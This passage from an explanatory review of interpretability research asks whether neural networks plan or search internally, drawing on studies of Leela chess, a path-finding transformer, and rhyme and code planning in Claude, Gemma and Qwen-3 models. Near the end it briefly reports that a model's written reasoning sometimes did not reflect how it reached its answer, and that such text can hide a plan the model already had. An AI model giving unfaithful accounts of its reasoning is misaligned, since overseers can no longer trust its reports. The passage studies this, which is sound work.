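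Leela can also predict who will win from a given position. When Sandmann and colleagues gave it the positions after both moves, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0 percent of the puzzles. An effective search would use these evaluations to choose a move, but Leela did not reliably do so in one pass.

### Finding a path in a tree

Researchers identified most of the algorithm that a third kind of network uses. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a chosen endpoint. The prompt listed the tree's connections in random order, and the model had to output the path one node at a time. The model found the whole path in 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

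The model works backward from the goal. Its first layer stores each connection at the position of the lower node. Each later layer can then move one step up the tree, from the current node to its parent, so the model can climb five steps before it outputs the next node.

The researchers tested this by swapping an attention head's output between different trees that had the same node at the relevant step. If the head represents only that node, the swap should not affect performance, and performance stayed close to normal for paths of up to five steps. For longer paths, the model also works backward from other nodes in parallel, stores the resulting pieces of the path at otherwise unused positions in the prompt, and joins pieces that overlap.

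The model plans while comparing almost no candidates. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so tracing a path upward from the goal involves no choices. For long paths, the model also has a fallback that is closer to search. It identifies the nodes it could visit next and lowers the scores of those with no children, which avoids some dead ends but looks only one step ahead.

Each of these networks performs only one task, so none of them can show that different tasks share a search process. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but in a separately trained network. The single-task networks do show how closely planning can be tied to a particular task. Leela, for example, has 22 attention heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight. The network uses such heads to work out the consequences of future knight moves, and they would be of little use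 for planning anything but chess.

### Rhymes and code in language models

A language model could in principle use one planner for many tasks. Most work on the planning that models do without writing it out concerns rhyme. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to complete the couplet. The model's line ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "a powerful habit".

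The two words look like candidates, and the experiment shows that their features affect what the model writes, but not that the model worked out a line for each word and compared the results. The features may simply have been active to different degrees because "rabbit" goes well with "carrot". *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and that inserting a chosen word's features made that word appear in the line in 70 percent of 25 poems.

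Other models can write a rhyming line without such a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed some of the words in between, and removed the later word. No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" began to affect the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model seems to have chosen the rhyme only then.

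The same model appeared to plan in some programming exercises. Of 60 exercises it solved, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. One exercise was to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the "1", and suppressing that feature made the model close its brackets early and omit the sorting rule.

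Suppressing such a feature might instead erase the model's representation of what the exercise requires, with the same effect on the code. Another example is more doubtful. When the model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced its plan to write a "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction. A language model reads from left to right, so at that word it had not yet processed what it was supposed to find. Activity there cannot represent a plan for this problem, although it may affect the solution in some other way.

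Nainani and colleagues also found two competing plans in the version of the model without instruction tuning. Its activity promoted both the "2" of the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one, and the model wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. As with "rabbit" and "habit", the competing candidates affected the output, but nothing indicates that the model evaluated where each would lead.

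Language models may commonly hold information about alternative continuations. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed models' internal states into a limited set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. They found that models keep information about correct continuations other than the one they choose. A model would need this information to compare continuations, but the measure is purely statistical, so it cannot show whether the information influences the choice.

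The need for interventions is especially clear in *Where's the Plan?*, in which Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from activity at the line break. They then swapped in activity from a prompt whose first line ended in a different rhyme and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme. The table gives the percentages when activity in all layers was replaced at once.

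| Model | At the first line's last word | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The other models continued to use the first line's last word while generating the second line, even when a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is much larger than Gemma-3-27B.

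Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When they redirected only this path, the model produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when they replaced everything at the line break in the most effective layer. These estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the researchers did not test the heads on other tasks. The heads move a constraint on the line's ending, so they are more like the copying heads found in several tasks than a mechanism that compares endings.

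Jacopin found that the heads that repeatedly carried rhyme decisions did not overlap with the ten most important heads for recalling facts. This provides little evidence about whether planning tasks share heads. Recalling facts is not planning, so it can serve only as a control, and the study has no second planning task. Two random groups this small would also usually not overlap in a model with hundreds of heads. A correction from July 2026 reports that the interventions worked at the last token of the prompt and not at the line break. In the study's main example, the rhyming word came immediately after that token, which leaves little room for planning.

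### Piecemeal planning in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) compares several kinds of planning in the same models. It defines *latent planning* by two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word or concept, at least two tokens ahead, causes the model to produce that word or concept. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to it. If a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", that may be forward planning. It is backward planning only if this representation also causes the model to write the "is" before "Austin", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

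They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found the relevant features with *transcoders*, auxiliary networks trained to reproduce the output of each MLP block. Their main task requires choosing between "a" and "an". To correctly continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model must already represent the word "accountant". Similar tasks required choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, and between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun.

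All the models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. The two smallest never chose "an". Performance on "an" improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of these cases right. The smaller models could work out the later word but failed to make the earlier word agree with it. In the number task, some calculated the right answer and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

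When the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five when a model had failed made it more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". When the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters failed, few of these features were active, but amplifying them still made "an" more likely, so these models seem to have an incomplete version of the same mechanism.

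The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed these features while holding all others fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those for the article. However, adding the planned word's features to other text often made the models write that word but seldom made them write "a" or "an", which fits less well with this account.

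A longer-range test used couplets. The largest of the five models produced a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time. Larger models seemed to begin the second line with little planning. As that line neared its end, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This broadly agrees with Ma and Rui, who found that Qwen-3 models keep relying on the first line's last word.

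Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the original rhyme's features and strengthened those of a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under the intervention. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been easier to produce after the line written under the intervention. With the intervention still active, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both versions.

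The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active early enough to produce the phrase "in the night". When the researchers added such features to simple stories, larger models more often adjusted the words before the target word to fit it. Only a few outputs were coherent, contained the target word and led up to it properly.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities and no unified mechanism. When planning succeeds, features for a later word often activate features that prepare for it, but the circuits differ between tasks. They suggest that a model learns to plan where planning reduces its training errors enough to be worth the capacity. Planning would therefore help more with choosing articles, where errors are frequent, than with writing couplets, which are rare.

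The conclusion is plausible and fits the shallow-circuits view, but the experiments do not rule out a shared component, because the researchers did not disable the parts used in one kind of planning and then test another. Uneven performance is also compatible with a shared planner that the model fails to use on some tasks, much as GPT-2 Medium failed to properly use its inhibition heads. However, the researchers found nothing that looks like a planner. The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant, whether or not the model is planning, so tasks that used them would share a concept rather than a way of choosing among plans.

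The results also cover only one family of models, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger and more capable than the largest model in it. The tasks involve looking ahead by a few words, or by one line at most. None requires a model to compare two long courses of action, so the tasks might not have used a general planner even if the models had one. Planning improved with model size, but this trend does not show whether larger models merge their separate abilities or just acquire more of them.

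Training could matter as much as model size. In ordinary pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text, so if it fails to plan for "an", it makes only one error before the right article appears in its input anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

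### Search in written reasoning

The Qwen-3 experiments tested planning that models do without writing it down. A model that reasons in writing can propose a plan, check it, reject it and try another. If its final choice depends on comparing these plans, the model and its text together meet the definition of search, even if no single pass through the network compares them.

The complete Leela engine works in a similar way. Its network proposes moves and evaluates positions, while a hand-written search program tracks the candidates and selects which to explore further. In a language model, the same weights that propose and evaluate plans also determine when to abandon one, so part of the search procedure must be learned.

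One obstacle to a general planner is the fixed number of layers in a single pass, which limited the path-finding model to climbing five steps at a time. Writing removes this obstacle. Brinkmann and colleagues note that written intermediate steps would let a model spread its reasoning over many tokens. Each new token passes through all the layers again, so the same weights can work first on a problem and then on its parts. Vendrov's objection that self-calling search suits only recurrent networks is therefore much weaker for models that reason in writing.

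It also becomes harder to tell what tasks share. A model might write "that fails, so try another way" in both a proof and a travel plan, but use separate circuits to propose and judge the steps in each. The tasks would then share only a general routine of proposing, checking and starting over, which could be simple. Bush and colleagues compare their Sokoban network's revised plans to the self-corrections of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, but this similarity in behavior does not imply that the two models use a similar mechanism.

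The four-part test still applies. An experimenter could look for components that make a model abandon a failed attempt at a proof, then disable them while the model plans a journey. If the tasks share this part of the search, the model should then persist with bad routes but still write fluently and recall facts.

The second condition is easier to test in writing than inside a network, because experimenters can edit the text. If a model has written that one route takes three hours and another takes five, they can swap the numbers and let the model continue. A model that still picks the original route did not base its choice on the written comparison. This may happen, since Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku included examples of written reasoning that did not reflect how the model reached its answer. Hanna and Ameisen describe these as cases in which the model was planning toward a particular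 answer, so a written search can hide a plan the model already had.
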